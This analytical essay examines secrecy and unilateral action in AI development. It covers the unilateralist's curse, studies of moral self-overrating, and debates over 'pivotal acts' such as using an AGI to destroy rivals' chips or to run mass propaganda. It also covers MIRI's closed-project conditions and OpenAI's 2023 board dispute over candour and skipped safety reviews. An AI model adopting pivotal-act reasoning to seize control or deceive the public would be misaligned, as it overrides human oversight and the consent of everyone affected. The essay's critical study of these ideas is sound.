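Agents who cannot talk to one another can still correct their own estimates. An agent's choice matters only if everyone else holds back, so each agent should ask what the action is probably worth given that everyone else has judged it harmful. In one version of the model, where actions are as likely to be good as bad, each of four agents should act only if its estimate is above 1. This threshold would cut the chance that someone carries out an action worth −1 from about 50% to 9%.

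People who still disagree can keep their opinions but defer to others in how they act. They can follow existing laws, accept a majority vote, or act only if they think a majority would support them. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until scientists agreed on guidelines at the Asilomar conference in February 1975.

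A vote among those able to act leaves out everyone else the action would affect, including people who could have acquired the ability but thought it wrong to do so. A vote among frontier labs, for instance, would exclude anyone who had decided against founding one because it seemed too dangerous.

Bostrom and colleagues accept the objection that rational agents can allow for the curse, as the four agents above do, but they doubt that real people can do the calculation. Secrecy also makes the calculation harder, because the right correction depends on how many others face the same choice. A company that cannot tell whether it has two secret rivals or twenty does not know how cautious to be.

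Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, pointed out that institutions often deal with the problem already. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should normally pass it on, because later stages of testing exist to catch such dangers. He thought the curse mattered most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and he gave future AI as an example of all three.

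A harder objection is that history contains many valuable lone dissenters. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was, although most people with access to them presumably opposed a leak. An earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) called it "embarrassing" that the principle seemed to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church. It also warned that conformity could help groups that are already powerful, since a criminal cartel works better if none of its bosses breaks ranks.

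*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online reply, gives more examples of dissenters, including Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands, and Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery. It argues that people already face more than enough pressure to conform, including loyalty to friends and the threat of losing funding or going to prison. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember dissenters' successes better than their failures, and that the pressure to conform may be weaker in science than it used to be. A reader of the online reply suggested a compromise: "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally." Agreement within a group is good evidence only if its members reached their views independently.

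These examples weaken the case for a general rule against acting alone, but they give little support to organisations that keep secrets. Ellsberg and Galileo made information public, so their cases support a whistleblower at an AI company at least as well as its executives. Tubman did depend on secrecy, but the people she deceived were enforcing slavery and had no right to know. The public has a much better claim to know about dangers that an AI company might impose on it.

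### When the errors are biased

The model's assumption that people's errors are unbiased is generous. Suppose each of the five agents tends to overrate the action by half a standard deviation. A single agent then takes the harmful action 31% of the time, and at least one of the five does so 84% of the time. Averaging their estimates still leaves a 13% chance of going ahead, compared with 1% without the bias, because averaging cancels random errors but not a shared bias. Consulting people with the same outlook and financial interests may therefore correct very little.

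In *The Illusion of Moral Superiority*, the psychologists Tappin and McKay (2016) tested whether people overrate their own goodness. They asked people recruited online to rate themselves and the average person on 30 traits, and analysed 270 people's answers. On average, participants rated their own honesty at 5.9 out of 7 and the average person's at 4.4.

Some of this gap is reasonable, because people know less about strangers than about themselves and may cautiously rate strangers near the middle of the scale. Tappin and McKay estimated how large a gap such caution would justify, based on how similar people's ratings of themselves were, and treated the rest as irrational. The irrational part had an effect size of 1.11 for moral traits, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.8 large. It was 0.79 for traits such as competence and about zero for sociability. About 90% of participants irrationally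 inflated their moral qualities.

The study is strong evidence that people's belief in their own goodness is a poor guide to how they compare with others. But it did not test whether people who feel superior behave any worse. Its participants also compared themselves with an imagined average person, whereas AI executives compare themselves with particular rivals they know something about.

People also judge those who benefit them too kindly. *Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias* (Lu, Miazek and Bocian, 2025) reports five preregistered experiments. In the first, nearly 700 Americans did a typing task. The experimenters told them that they had made about twice as many mistakes as another participant, and that a third person would decide how to split a £1 penalty between the two. Some learned that this person had unfairly given them the smaller share,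 and others that the person had fairly given them the larger one. Those who gained from the unfair decision rated the decider as more moral than did those who lost from the fair one (4.35 versus 3.88 on a seven-point scale, an effect size of 0.30).

Three further experiments (2,239 people) found the bias again, with effect sizes between 0.14 and 0.39. Telling participants that they would have to justify their judgements did not reduce it. Explaining the bias beforehand had removed it in the first experiment, but a fifth experiment, with 641 people, found no evidence that explaining it and also requiring people to justify their judgements helped. If this holds inside companies, employees who own shares may judge their leaders too kindly, and asking them to write down their reasons may not help much. However, participants faced no penalty for a bad judgement, so the result is little evidence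 about inspectors who can impose one.

### Does a good record loosen later conduct?

A company that has done a lot for safety might feel entitled to cut corners elsewhere. Psychologists call this moral licensing, and the evidence for it is much weaker than its fame suggests.

In an influential 2001 experiment, participants chose the best of five job applicants. The outstanding candidate was a white woman, a Black man or a white man, depending on the group. Those who could pick the woman or the Black man were later more willing to say that a different job suited men or white people better, as if the first choice had proved they were not prejudiced. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Licensing via Credentials*, repeated the experiment with 932 people and found no consistent effect. The effect was close to zero for ethnicity (0.02 to 0.08) and was reversed for gender (−0.38 to −0.50). A related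 experiment from the original research had found an effect of 0.87 among men, but a large multi-site replication found only 0.14.

*Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* (Rotella, Jung and colleagues, 2025) combined 115 experiments with 21,770 participants. The average effect was 0.26 in published studies and 0.02 in unpublished ones, a sign that journals had favoured positive results. The effect was 0.65 when other people directly observed the participants and 0.13 when nobody did. Correcting for publication bias reduced these figures to 0.51 and about zero.

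The result for observed participants suggests that people relax once others think well of them. But it rests on only 11 effects and 546 people, and the corrected estimate is compatible with anything from no effect to 0.79. It also does not support critics of secrecy, because licensing seems to disappear when nobody is watching. A reputation for safety might make a company slightly less careful in public, but these experiments do not establish that it does.

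### Wrongdoing for a good cause

Researchers who study the police use the term "noble cause corruption" for misconduct that people present as serving a greater good. *Why Police Pull Back?* (2026) quotes an officer who disobeyed an order to abandon a high-speed chase and said, "I couldn't let that criminal get away." Interviews like this show how people defend misconduct afterwards, but the noble cause may not have been their reason at the time.

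Such causes might influence people before they act. *Compliance Disengagement in Research* (2015) quotes the psychologist Albert Bandura as saying that people do not usually behave badly until they have convinced themselves that it is right. *Motivated Interpretations of Deceptive Information* (2021), a review of research on lying, gives a small example. People who rolled a die three times but earned money only for the first roll lied more about that roll than people who rolled once. They seem to have reported the best number they had seen, which felt less like lying than inventing one.

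*Cost-free charity facilitates dishonesty in a dice-rolling experiment* (Mokos, Fedor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a good cause increases cheating. Participants privately rolled a die 20 times, each time after seeing a number that a partner had supposedly rolled. They could win money only if they reported the same number as the partner, which honest players would do about 3.3 times in 20. For half of the participants, a win also produced a small donation to a charity they had chosen, at no cost to them. The partner was a computer, which reported honest numbers to some participants and suspiciously high ones to others.

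Without the charity, there was no clear sign of cheating. With it, the typical participant reported four matches if the partner seemed honest and five if the partner seemed to cheat, both significantly more than chance. But the increase over the no-charity results was significant only if the partner seemed to cheat, when it was about a third.

Earlier experiments also gave conflicting results. Mokos and colleagues describe one in which people seemed to lie more for a cancer charity than others had lied for themselves, but that experiment had no control group of its own. In another, people cheated less when the money went to an anonymous stranger. A good cause probably makes small lies easier in some circumstances, particularly when the liar also gains. Nobody has shown that the effect grows with the importance of the cause.

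Strong moral beliefs may also make people slower to notice that they are wrong. *The Dark Side of Moral Conviction* (Decety, Cohen and Cao, 2025), a review of research on the subject, concludes that people hold highly moralised beliefs with great confidence and become unwilling to seek information that might correct them. Such beliefs can also give people the courage to oppose injustice even when doing so harms them personally. Both effects can apply to the executive who hides a danger for the greater good and to the employee who reveals it.

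### How far the experiments apply to AI companies

None of these experiments tested AI executives or anyone else who controls a dangerous technology. Most participants were members of the public who answered questions online or played games for small sums. Executives have more time, expert advice and a reputation to lose, which could make them more careful. They also have fortunes at stake and subordinates who may hesitate to contradict them, which could make their bias worse.

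The tendency to overrate one's own morality is the most likely to carry over to people who run AI companies, because it was large and nearly everyone in the study showed it. Tappin and McKay also cite research in which violent criminals considered themselves more moral than law-abiding people. The tendency seems to persist in people who live very differently, so it would be unreasonable to assume that running an AI company removes it. The evidence on good causes is suggestive at best, and moral licensing is too doubtful to support any conclusion about these companies.

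### When someone really is more careful

Even if nearly everyone overrates their own care, a few of those who believe they are more careful than others are right. Dismissing every such claim as bias would also be a mistake, and a serious one if it led governments to treat careful and reckless developers alike. The experiments show only that outsiders should give the claim little weight.

To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose that one in four AI developers is unusually careful. If careful and careless developers are equally likely to call themselves careful, hearing a developer say so leaves the probability that it is careful at 25%. Now suppose that 60% of careful developers would delay a profitable product to fix a safety problem, but only 15% of careless ones would. Seeing a developer do this raises the probability that it is careful to 57%. Useful evidence of care is therefore something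 that a careless developer would be unlikely to produce.

Several kinds of outside evidence could meet this standard:

- Costs that the developer accepted for safety, such as lost sales or a delayed launch, when it had no commercial reason to accept them.
- Predictions about its own systems' dangers that it recorded in advance and that someone else later scored.
- Results from outside testers who examined it and its rivals in the same way and chose for themselves what to publish.
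- Cases in which staff objected to a plan, the leadership changed course, and the objectors kept their jobs and influence.

Each of these kinds of evidence can mislead. A company may have a hidden commercial reason for a delay, or may choose predictions that are easy to get right. Several kinds of evidence together would be harder to fake. They would also have to cover rivals, because the premise is that the company is more careful than the people it withholds information from.

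Secrecy makes most of this evidence harder to obtain, even when the developer deserves trust. The developer can still show what it withholds to a few independent people and commit in advance to accepting their judgement when they disagree with it. A developer that is right to think itself careful should expect to do well under this arrangement, so a refusal needs an explanation other than the danger of publishing.

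## Pivotal acts: one group's plan to stop everyone else's AI

A developer that thinks it is more careful than its rivals could hide its methods from them. It could also try to build a powerful AI first and use it to stop theirs. This is the usual example of a pivotal act, Yudkowsky's term for an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. The term also covers acts that attack nobody. In one of his examples, an AI copies the minds of fifty researchers into computers and runs them at 10,000 times normal speed, giving them centuries to work on alignment while days or weeks pass for everyone else.

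Researchers once used "pivotal" for catastrophes too, but by late 2021 they had narrowed it to good events that secure a win for humanity or make one far more likely, because they kept needing a word for those. Yudkowsky gave the term a "guarded" definition, meaning he expected people to stretch it and asked them not to. He had in mind a researcher who takes money for AI safety and then writes about self-driving lorries and unemployment, an easier subject. That researcher can always argue that unemployment slows growth, slow growth makes countries hostile, and hostile countries race to build AI.

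Yudkowsky compared AI development to dealing from a pack of cards in which the aces are superintelligences, AIs far more capable than people. Red aces are good and black aces are fatal. Raising the share of red aces from 10% to 90% would be pivotal. Raising it from 50% to 51% would be highly desirable but not pivotal.

The guard is a sensible check on grant applications, but it also excludes most slow and cooperative measures, such as better relations between countries, because each is only one influence among many. Someone who looks only for pivotal acts will tend to find sudden actions that a single group could take, and a group has more reason to hide those than a diplomatic effort.

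### Reasoning backwards from a good future

In a fundraising post, MIRI (2017) explained why it thought a good future would probably depend on an act of this kind. It worked backward from that future, asking at each step what would most likely have come just before, until it reached something people could do today. MIRI hardly mentioned secrecy until it came to the project that would build the AI, so the right-hand column below is mostly interpretation.

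| What has to happen | MIRI's reason | Where secrecy comes in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A stable period before anyone settles the long-run future | People who rush to lock in one idea of the best future will probably make catastrophic mistakes | Somebody has to keep the most dangerous AI out of other hands throughout |
| An end to the acute risk, the time when someone might soon cause a catastrophe with AGI | People who make irreversible decisions in a hurry will get them badly wrong | Anyone who plans to end the risk by force has a reason to hide the plan from its targets |
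| A technology that can end the risk | Several future technologies might do it | MIRI did not name them |
| A minimal aligned AGI that develops this technology | AGI will probably arrive first, and each extra ability makes it harder to align | Someone who stole the AGI could remove its safeguards |
| A trustworthy project with a lead, which understands its own system | Safety work takes time | Publishing methods shortens the lead |

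Finally, the plan requires researchers to choose AGI designs that people can understand and align. MIRI saw its research as contributing to this, and in 2017 it still planned to share its insights with leading developers. It adopted its nondisclosed-by-default policy a year later.

Some readers mistook the chain for MIRI's own plan. Rob Bensinger, who worked there, wrote in *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”* that MIRI was not trying to build AGI, and that the chain showed what MIRI would be "least surprised to see happen" if things turned out well. Others had read "minimal aligned AGI" as permission to do minimal alignment work. Bensinger answered that developers should work extremely hard on safety and keep the system's abilities to a minimum.

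The first correction matters a great deal for secrecy. Reasoning backwards from success shows what success would probably look like, not that success is likely or that a given group should attempt it. If each of seven conditions had an 80% chance of being met once the earlier ones were, all seven would be met only 21% of the time. A group that met most of the conditions but failed one might leave the world worse off than if it had never tried.

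### The conditions for a closed project

MIRI promised to say more about the trustworthy project, and Yudkowsky had just described one. He often complained that there was "no good guy group in AGI", and an AI researcher had asked him to list the qualities such a group would need. He wrote his answer, *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, in November 2017, and MIRI published it in 2022. Two of his six conditions are that the project has enough money, talent and computing power to stay at least a year ahead, and that its technical leader deeply understands how alignment could fail. The other four bear directly on secrecy.

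| Condition | Bare minimum | Adequate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trustworthy command | Those in control do not reject the very idea of aligning AGI | Everyone in command understands the danger, and the board accepts that technical leaders may be ready to erase the AI if the board tries to release it |
| Research closure | Staff tolerate colleagues who want to keep code and ideas secret | Everyone agrees with closure, and people learn only what they need to know |
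| Operational security | Strangers cannot wander through the building | Major governments could not quietly steal the code without an unusual effort, and all staff pass checks like those for a security clearance |
| Commitment to the common good | Nobody in charge openly praises dictatorship | Leaders resist acting on everything that seems a good idea to them, and put not destroying humanity first |

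Yudkowsky argued for closure because he expected a period of at least a year in which the project had an AGI that it could not yet align well enough to perform a pivotal act. During that time, anyone with the code would be able to remove its safeguards, run it at full power and destroy the world. He also guessed that even if only the key ideas leaked, another group could build a fatal AGI with a tenth of the labour.

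If this forecast is right, disclosure would make catastrophe almost certain, and hardly any harm from secrecy could outweigh that. But the numbers are one person's guesses about a technology that did not exist. The forecast also justifies secrecy only for code and methods, because a thief could do nothing with the names of the people in command or the rules they must follow.

Yudkowsky defines closure as the ability to keep findings "within a trustworthy section" of the organisation, so it requires trustworthiness as well as secrecy. A company that keeps its research secret without meeting his other conditions has only part of what he asked for. In 2017 MIRI did not believe that any existing project met all the conditions, so no company at the time could use the argument to claim that its secrecy made the world safe. Yudkowsky did think that more closure would help DeepMind, which he considered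 closer than OpenAI to having a chance, but in the same sentence he also named better security, a deeper understanding of alignment and trustworthy command.

It is hard to see how an outsider, such as a government or a donor, could independently check the conditions. Yudkowsky thought that people with ordinary caution might be unable to recognise the deeper caution he wanted. He wrote that a new project's path to getting it "essentially has to go through trusting me or Nate Soares", though he allowed that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano might also be able to lead one. He regretted that he could not give instructions that worked without particular people. This is an unusually strong version of the responsible-actor premise, though he may have been right about how rare the skill was.

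The power involved makes a test more necessary. Yudkowsky expected the first aligned AGI to be too weak to defend against a superintelligence, so its operators would have to prevent or closely monitor every other use of AGI. That would give them a veto over anything humanity later did with the technology. He concluded that the operators must be exceptionally committed to the common good. One could equally conclude that no closed group should hold such a veto, since everyone else would live under it without having known about the plan.

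Yudkowsky did not want governments to hold it either. He thought a single worldwide project would be ideal if nobody untrustworthy controlled it, but that nobody could create one in the real world. He expected an attempt to produce a more dangerous competitor, under a commander such as Donald Trump, Vladimir Putin or the United Nations Security Council. His project would therefore have to keep its code from governments, which might steal it or take command of the project.

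MIRI published the headings of its list of conditions in 2017 but kept the details private for more than four years. A reader asked twice about the promised details. Replying in the comments on *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”*, Bensinger explained that some of the topics were "reasonably sensitive" and that MIRI had repeatedly failed to word its thoughts in a way it felt comfortable publishing. When the list appeared, he added that MIRI had become less sure of the best path and more convinced that candid conversation would help. Until then, people joining or funding AI companies had to judge them without MIRI's fullest account of what would make one trustworthy.

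### "Burn all GPUs"

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in "AGI Ruin", a 2022 essay that Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, quotes in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022). Yudkowsky was much more pessimistic by then. He argued that once one group had the power to destroy the world, five more would have it within about two years. He concluded that the first group would have to stop the others, but that no AI weak enough to be safe would be strong enough to do this. His example of a way to stop them was to "burn all GPUs", the chips that train and run advanced AI.

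He did not recommend this. He said that every pivotal act he knew of was outside the Overton window, the range of ideas the public will seriously consider. He therefore chose an example that slightly overstated the power required, so that if anyone challenged him for proposing it, he could truthfully say he wasn't. He wrote elsewhere that he had a different act in mind, which was also outside the window but would be easier to align an AI to perform.

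This is a shallow secret, because Yudkowsky's readers knew that he was withholding an idea, even though they did not know what it was. They also knew roughly how drastic it was and that most people would object to it. He did not lie when he said that he did not advocate burning GPUs. But someone who heard that denial without reading his written explanation might have assumed that his real idea was milder.

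His stated reason for the substitution is harder to defend than the secrecy itself. He said he expected people to object to his real idea, and they are entitled to object to a plan that would change their lives. Such a plan would probably fail Kant's publicity test. He may also have feared that the details would be an information hazard, but he did not give that as his reason.

In his favour, he chose an alarming example when he could have used bland language. Replying to Critch in the comments on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he said he had written "burn all GPUs" "to be frank about these things being scary". Had he kept quiet, the public would not have learned from the example what sort of power a safety-minded group might want.

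### What is wrong with intending it

Critch had met at least a dozen people who seriously thought that the first company to build AGI should use it to shut down the others. He set out their argument in three steps:

1. AGI could cause human extinction unless its makers align it very carefully.
2. If the first group to build safe AGI lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI that kills everyone.
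3. So the first group should use its AGI to destroy the hardware of the rest.

Critch accepted the first two steps, except that he would have written "the world lets" rather than "the group lets". The change exposes a gap in the argument, because even if someone must stop unsafe projects, it need not be the company with the AGI. Long before it has AGI, the company will probably have built other things that astonish people. It can show these to influential outsiders with no stake in the company, who can help bring in regulation. Critch agreed that humanity should be able to shut down a runaway AI in an emergency, but he objected to AI companies planning to do it themselves.

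This is also an argument against secrecy. Regulators can act only on evidence they have seen, so a company that hides its most alarming results prevents them from responding, and may then conclude that it has no choice but to act alone.

Critch also argued that merely intending a pivotal act does harm, even if the group never carries it out:

- The group has to hire people who will accept a hostile stance towards the rest of the world, so other institutions will not want to work with it.
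- As it grows, its members start to distrust one another, because any colleague with ordinary opinions might betray the plan.
- Once it has a powerful technology, it feels pressure to act before competitors can defend themselves, which encourages rashness.
- Competitors learn of the intention when staff change jobs. They then fear for their property and even their safety, and race harder to get there first.

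Critch pointed out that an employer also has to worry about its own AI, because staff who would break into other companies for the greater good might steal it if their idea of the greater good changed.

Hiding the intention would not remove most of these problems. Colleagues would have more reason to distrust one another if only some knew the plan, and one departing employee could reveal it. Critch gave no data for his predictions, but Musk's emails about DeepMind lend some support to the one about racing, since suspicion alone made Musk want to hurry.

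### Could anyone else do it?

The researcher John Wentworth argued against Critch's alternative by pointing to gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. Governments have not banned it, even though people have proposed plenty of regulations and demonstrated how frightening it is. Wentworth doubted that a demonstration of dangerous AI would work any better, because the commercial pressure to continue is far stronger and the dangers are harder to see. Yudkowsky told Critch to get gain-of-function research banned first, since that should be vastly simpler. Critch answered that giving up on mainstream institutions was not productive.

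Wentworth accepted that the intention had downsides but thought Critch had not compared them with anything. He estimated that a group aiming to act alone would be "multiple orders of magnitude" more likely to succeed, even allowing for the reactions of others.

Whether a secret pivotal act is better than open cooperation depends on how much harm the intention to attempt one does and how well cooperation works, and nobody has measured either. Suppose, with invented numbers, that humanity has a 20% chance of survival if nobody attempts anything, and 25% with open cooperation. A secret pivotal act has a 10% chance of working, which would guarantee survival. If the intention causes so much racing that the chance of survival after a failure falls to 10%, the overall chance is 19%, and cooperation is better. If that chance falls only to 18%, the overall chance is about 26%, and the secret plan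 is slightly better.

About a year later, Wentworth admitted that he had probably been somewhat too pessimistic. Governments had moved slightly closer to stopping work on more powerful AI, though he still did not expect a ban.

Another reader asked what the group would do the day after destroying the chips, when every government would regard it as an enemy and factories would make new ones. The reader argued that to keep the world safe, the group would need to defeat armies or become a world government, and that an AI that could do this safely might be nearly as hard to build as a fully aligned one. A defender agreed that destroying the chips once would not be pivotal unless something also stopped people replacing them. He suggested that AI-written propaganda might avoid a fight with governments, though he did not mean it as a realistic plan. The group would then be deceiving the public on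 a mass scale instead of attacking other people's property.

Someone else thought that a good team that happened to have such an AI should use it, after weighing the risk that the AI was unsafe against the risk of waiting. He asked whether there was any reason to expect teams to be biased when weighing these risks. There is, because most people overrate their own morality, and the unilateralist's curse makes the problem worse when several teams face the same choice.

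### Processes instead of acts

In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch accepted that humanity needed a large change of direction and proposed that many institutions should bring it about together, though he did not predict that this would succeed. He imagined a much more secure internet, with devices around the world that could shut down equipment running a rogue AI. Building all this would be a pivotal act if one company did it alone, and a pivotal process if several states and companies each built and installed parts of it. He thought the process would be safer because the world would change piece by piece, and easier because nobody would constantly be alarming everyone else.

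Yudkowsky asked who would control the devices, how they would watch every computer, and what violence countries would face if they refused. "It's easy for things to sound less scary when they're vague," he wrote. A later commenter added that the system might mistake an innocent program, possibly in China or Russia, for a rogue AI. These are fair questions, because a cooperative plan still involves force, and vagueness can hide that force as effectively as secrecy. But Yudkowsky also told Critch that nobody could judge whether Critch's proposal was less frightening until Critch made it less vague. This applies at least as well to the act that Yudkowsky had in mind and would not name.

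Bensinger welcomed the idea of pivotal processes, although he thought that if humanity does save itself, there is only a 2–5% chance that this will be how. He opposed making pivotal acts shameful to discuss because, if one turned out to be necessary, people would have to improvise it at the last minute instead of drawing on years of careful debate. He believed that many people who privately thought one necessary were already afraid to say so, and he wanted long, serious public conversations about all the options. He also distinguished a project that causes little harm itself from one that makes the world safer. For example, American regulators who restricted Covid-19 tests early in the pandemic reduced the harm from bad tests, but the lack of testing did far more harm.

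His point about shame identifies a weakness in Critch's position. A taboo might discourage some people from planning a pivotal act, but the rest would learn to keep quiet, making their plans deep secrets. Open discussion at least lets critics find flaws in such plans.

Another critic, who gave planned pivotal acts the same 2–5% that Bensinger gave processes, thought the term misled people by making them look for heroes. Engineers make a nuclear power station safe by adding many layers of protection, and rarely by one dramatic intervention. Bensinger replied that such a rule of thumb can't be used to tell when a situation is an exception, and that AGI would destroy the world by default unless somebody deliberately prevented it. This is probably the deepest disagreement in the debate. The case for one group acting in secret requires that many small measures cannot make AI safe. If they can,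 people can carry them out in public and correct them as they go.

### From a closed project to a public halt

MIRI's own reasoning eventually undermined the plan. By 2022, Yudkowsky and Soares knew of no new direction in alignment research promising enough to pursue themselves, according to Bensinger. If nobody can align even a minimal AGI in time, no group, however trustworthy, has a safe tool for performing a pivotal act. People and governments would then have to stop dangerous AI without using AGI.

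In 2023 Yudkowsky openly called for an international ban on large training runs, the computations that produce new models. His *Time* article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, came just after an open letter had asked for a six-month pause on the largest AI systems. He argued that making superhuman AI safe could easily take 30 years or more, and that humanity would not survive a failed first attempt to learn from it. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Soares became MIRI's president that year and Malo Bourgon became its chief executive. MIRI then made policy and public communication its priority.

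A halt, like the pivotal act of 2017, is meant to prevent anyone from building a fatal AI. But a halt binds every developer, including the careful ones, and works only if governments and companies know the rules, so most of the argument for secrecy no longer applies. A halt would still need monitoring and enforcement, so Yudkowsky's questions to Critch apply to MIRI's proposal too, but legislators and voters can ask them before it takes effect.

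By the end of 2025, MIRI had won endorsements for Yudkowsky and Soares's book from a retired three-star general, former White House national security officials and the economist Ben Bernanke. It said its goal was a world in which people understand the situation and respond adequately. MIRI still withholds some information, for more ordinary reasons. A MIRI employee wrote that fear of speeding up AI explained less of what it withheld than people supposed. The organisation does not publish complete lists of its work and spending because it wants to try many unusual things, each with a small chance of success, without having to justify each one in detail.

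### Companies and governments

In 2022 Critch reported that none of the leading AI companies seemed to be planning a pivotal act, at least not alone, and that every successful research group he spoke to rejected the argument for one. The companies' best-known public commitments, such as OpenAI's promise to help a careful competitor and Anthropic's "race to the top", are consistent with this. These statements are weaker evidence than Critch's conversations, because a company that intended to stop its rivals by force would have strong reason not to say so publicly.

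Parts of the 2017 reasoning are more popular than its conclusion. *Situational Awareness* argued for a national lead long enough to allow a slowdown at a dangerous moment. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report from outside government, warns that superintelligence could give "an unmatched strategic advantage" to whoever builds and controls it, and that American labs are vulnerable to Chinese espionage and sabotage. It shares Yudkowsky's concerns with staff screening, security against theft, control of the AI and the chain of command. But its project would serve one country, and Yudkowsky had opposed putting national leaders in command of AGI.

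Another proposal is that states should deter one another's most destabilising AI projects by threatening to disrupt them. This is closer to a pivotal act, since it would also stop other people's AI by force. But a threat deters only those who know about it, so a government that adopted this policy would have to announce it and could keep secret only the means of carrying it out.

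## Candour between executives and the board at OpenAI

Any plan to entrust AGI to one careful organisation needs somebody who can correct its leaders. At OpenAI, the nonprofit's board had that job. In November 2023 its directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying they could not rely on what he told them. Five days later he returned as chief executive, and three of the four directors who had voted against him were leaving the board.

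The dispute is a good test of the argument that high stakes justify secrecy, because telling the directors about a danger would not have revealed anything to a competitor or a hostile state.

### What the board was for

A nonprofit has no owners. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, told the jury in Musk's lawsuit that, as a result, its directors supervise the people who run the organisation rather than run it themselves. They also choose the chief executive and may dismiss one who is not advancing the mission. Musk's lawyers were paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, but this part of his evidence was a standard description of the role.

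In 2023, three of the board's six members, Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, worked at OpenAI. The other three were independent directors: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy expert at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Sutskever later recalled seeing McCauley at OpenAI's offices about as often as the board met. Independent directors like these learn most of what they know about a company from its executives.

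McCauley testified that she had been "cautiously optimistic" about the structure when she joined in 2018, because it was designed to resist pressure from investors. But it could work only if the leadership kept the board informed. The board depended on the leadership even more when it came to safety. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026) reports that Toner, in her testimony, compared making AI models to alchemy and said there was no clear-cut way to test whether they were safe. Without such a test, a director has to ask whether staff followed the review process and trust the answer.

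Information could also change how the directors behaved. OpenAI showed them GPT-4 in the summer of 2022, months before the public saw it. In a deposition quoted in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026), Toner said that D'Angelo then began to take his duties more seriously because the technology seemed to be advancing.

### Five days in November

*Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) reports that Toner, McCauley, D'Angelo and Sutskever signed the document dismissing Altman on 16 November 2023. The next day they announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". On the Sunday they added that his lack of transparency had undermined their ability to supervise the company. They gave no example in either statement.

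The directors had made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. She soon began working to bring Altman back, and they replaced her with Emmett Shear, formerly of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft offered to hire OpenAI's entire staff. More than 750 employees, nearly everyone, signed a letter threatening to accept. Murati's name was first on the list, and Sutskever signed too. He later testified that he had changed sides because he thought OpenAI "would be destroyed". When Altman returned, D'Angelo was the only one of the four to keep a seat.

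Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, acting as a committee of the new board, hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. In March 2024 OpenAI published a short summary of the findings but not the report. According to the summary, the previous board removed Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not because of concern about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. The lawyers concluded that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

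The summary did not say which of Altman's disputed statements were true, so it is little help in judging his candour. Shivon Zilis, a Musk associate who had sat on the board until early 2023, testified that nothing about the affair concerned her more than the firm's failure to tell the public what had really happened. McCauley doubted Taylor's impartiality because she recalled that he had known Altman for a long time. Sutskever knew of no reason to question either committee member's independence. The committee may have owed its witnesses confidentiality, but it could have published a finding on each allegation without naming them.

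### What the directors say they were not told

Toner gave her first long account on a podcast in May 2024, and Hetzner (2024) reported it in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*. She alleged that for years Altman had made the board's job very difficult by withholding information, misrepresenting events at the company and "in some cases outright lying". She said he had an innocuous-sounding explanation each time. Some of those explanations may have been true, so she stressed how they had accumulated over the years.

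Her best-known example was the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," she said. At the trial she added that this had not surprised her, because she was used to the board being poorly informed. Zilis testified that the entire board had voiced "extreme concern" about a release of that size without any communication. Zilis is not a neutral witness. She works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*.

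The second example concerned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invested in young companies. Altman sat on the board as a director with no financial interest in OpenAI. At a dinner, other investors asked D'Angelo about conflicts of interest involving the fund. He emailed the board and some executives to find out how it worked, and Toner said the directors learned from the replies that Altman owned it. They were concerned that he had not told them.

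The third began with a paper Toner co-wrote in October 2023, which presented Anthropic's approach to safety more favourably than OpenAI's. An executive could fairly object to a director publicly praising a competitor, and Sutskever thought the paper close to "obviously inappropriate" and at one point supported removing her. But Toner alleges that Altman responded by lying to other directors to push her off the board. According to McCauley, he falsely claimed that she had said Toner should obviously leave.

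When lawyers questioned McCauley about what had led to the dismissal, she confirmed six incidents. One was that Altman had allegedly stalled on adding an AI safety expert to the board. The directors had considered four such experts, and Toner recalled that Altman generally proposed people with start-up experience instead. That dispute is more about oversight than candour. The other five incidents concern what he told people or failed to tell them. The table lists these five and the startup fund, sorted by what each witness could know directly.

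| Allegation | What a witness knew directly | What depended on other people or records |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Altman did not tell the board before ChatGPT's release | Toner, McCauley and Zilis knew that they had received no notice | Why nobody told them |
| He did not disclose that he owned the startup fund | Toner saw the emails in which the board found out | Why he had not mentioned it |
| He did not disclose a test of GPT-4 in India that had skipped safety review | McCauley knew what he had told the board | Whether the test had skipped the review |
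| He wrongly said that the safety board had approved three additions to GPT-4 | The directors knew what he had told them | What the safety board had approved |
| He wrongly said that the legal department had exempted GPT-4 Turbo from safety review | Murati knew what he had told her | What the lawyers had advised |
| He misreported McCauley's view of Toner | McCauley knew what she had said | What he had told the other director |

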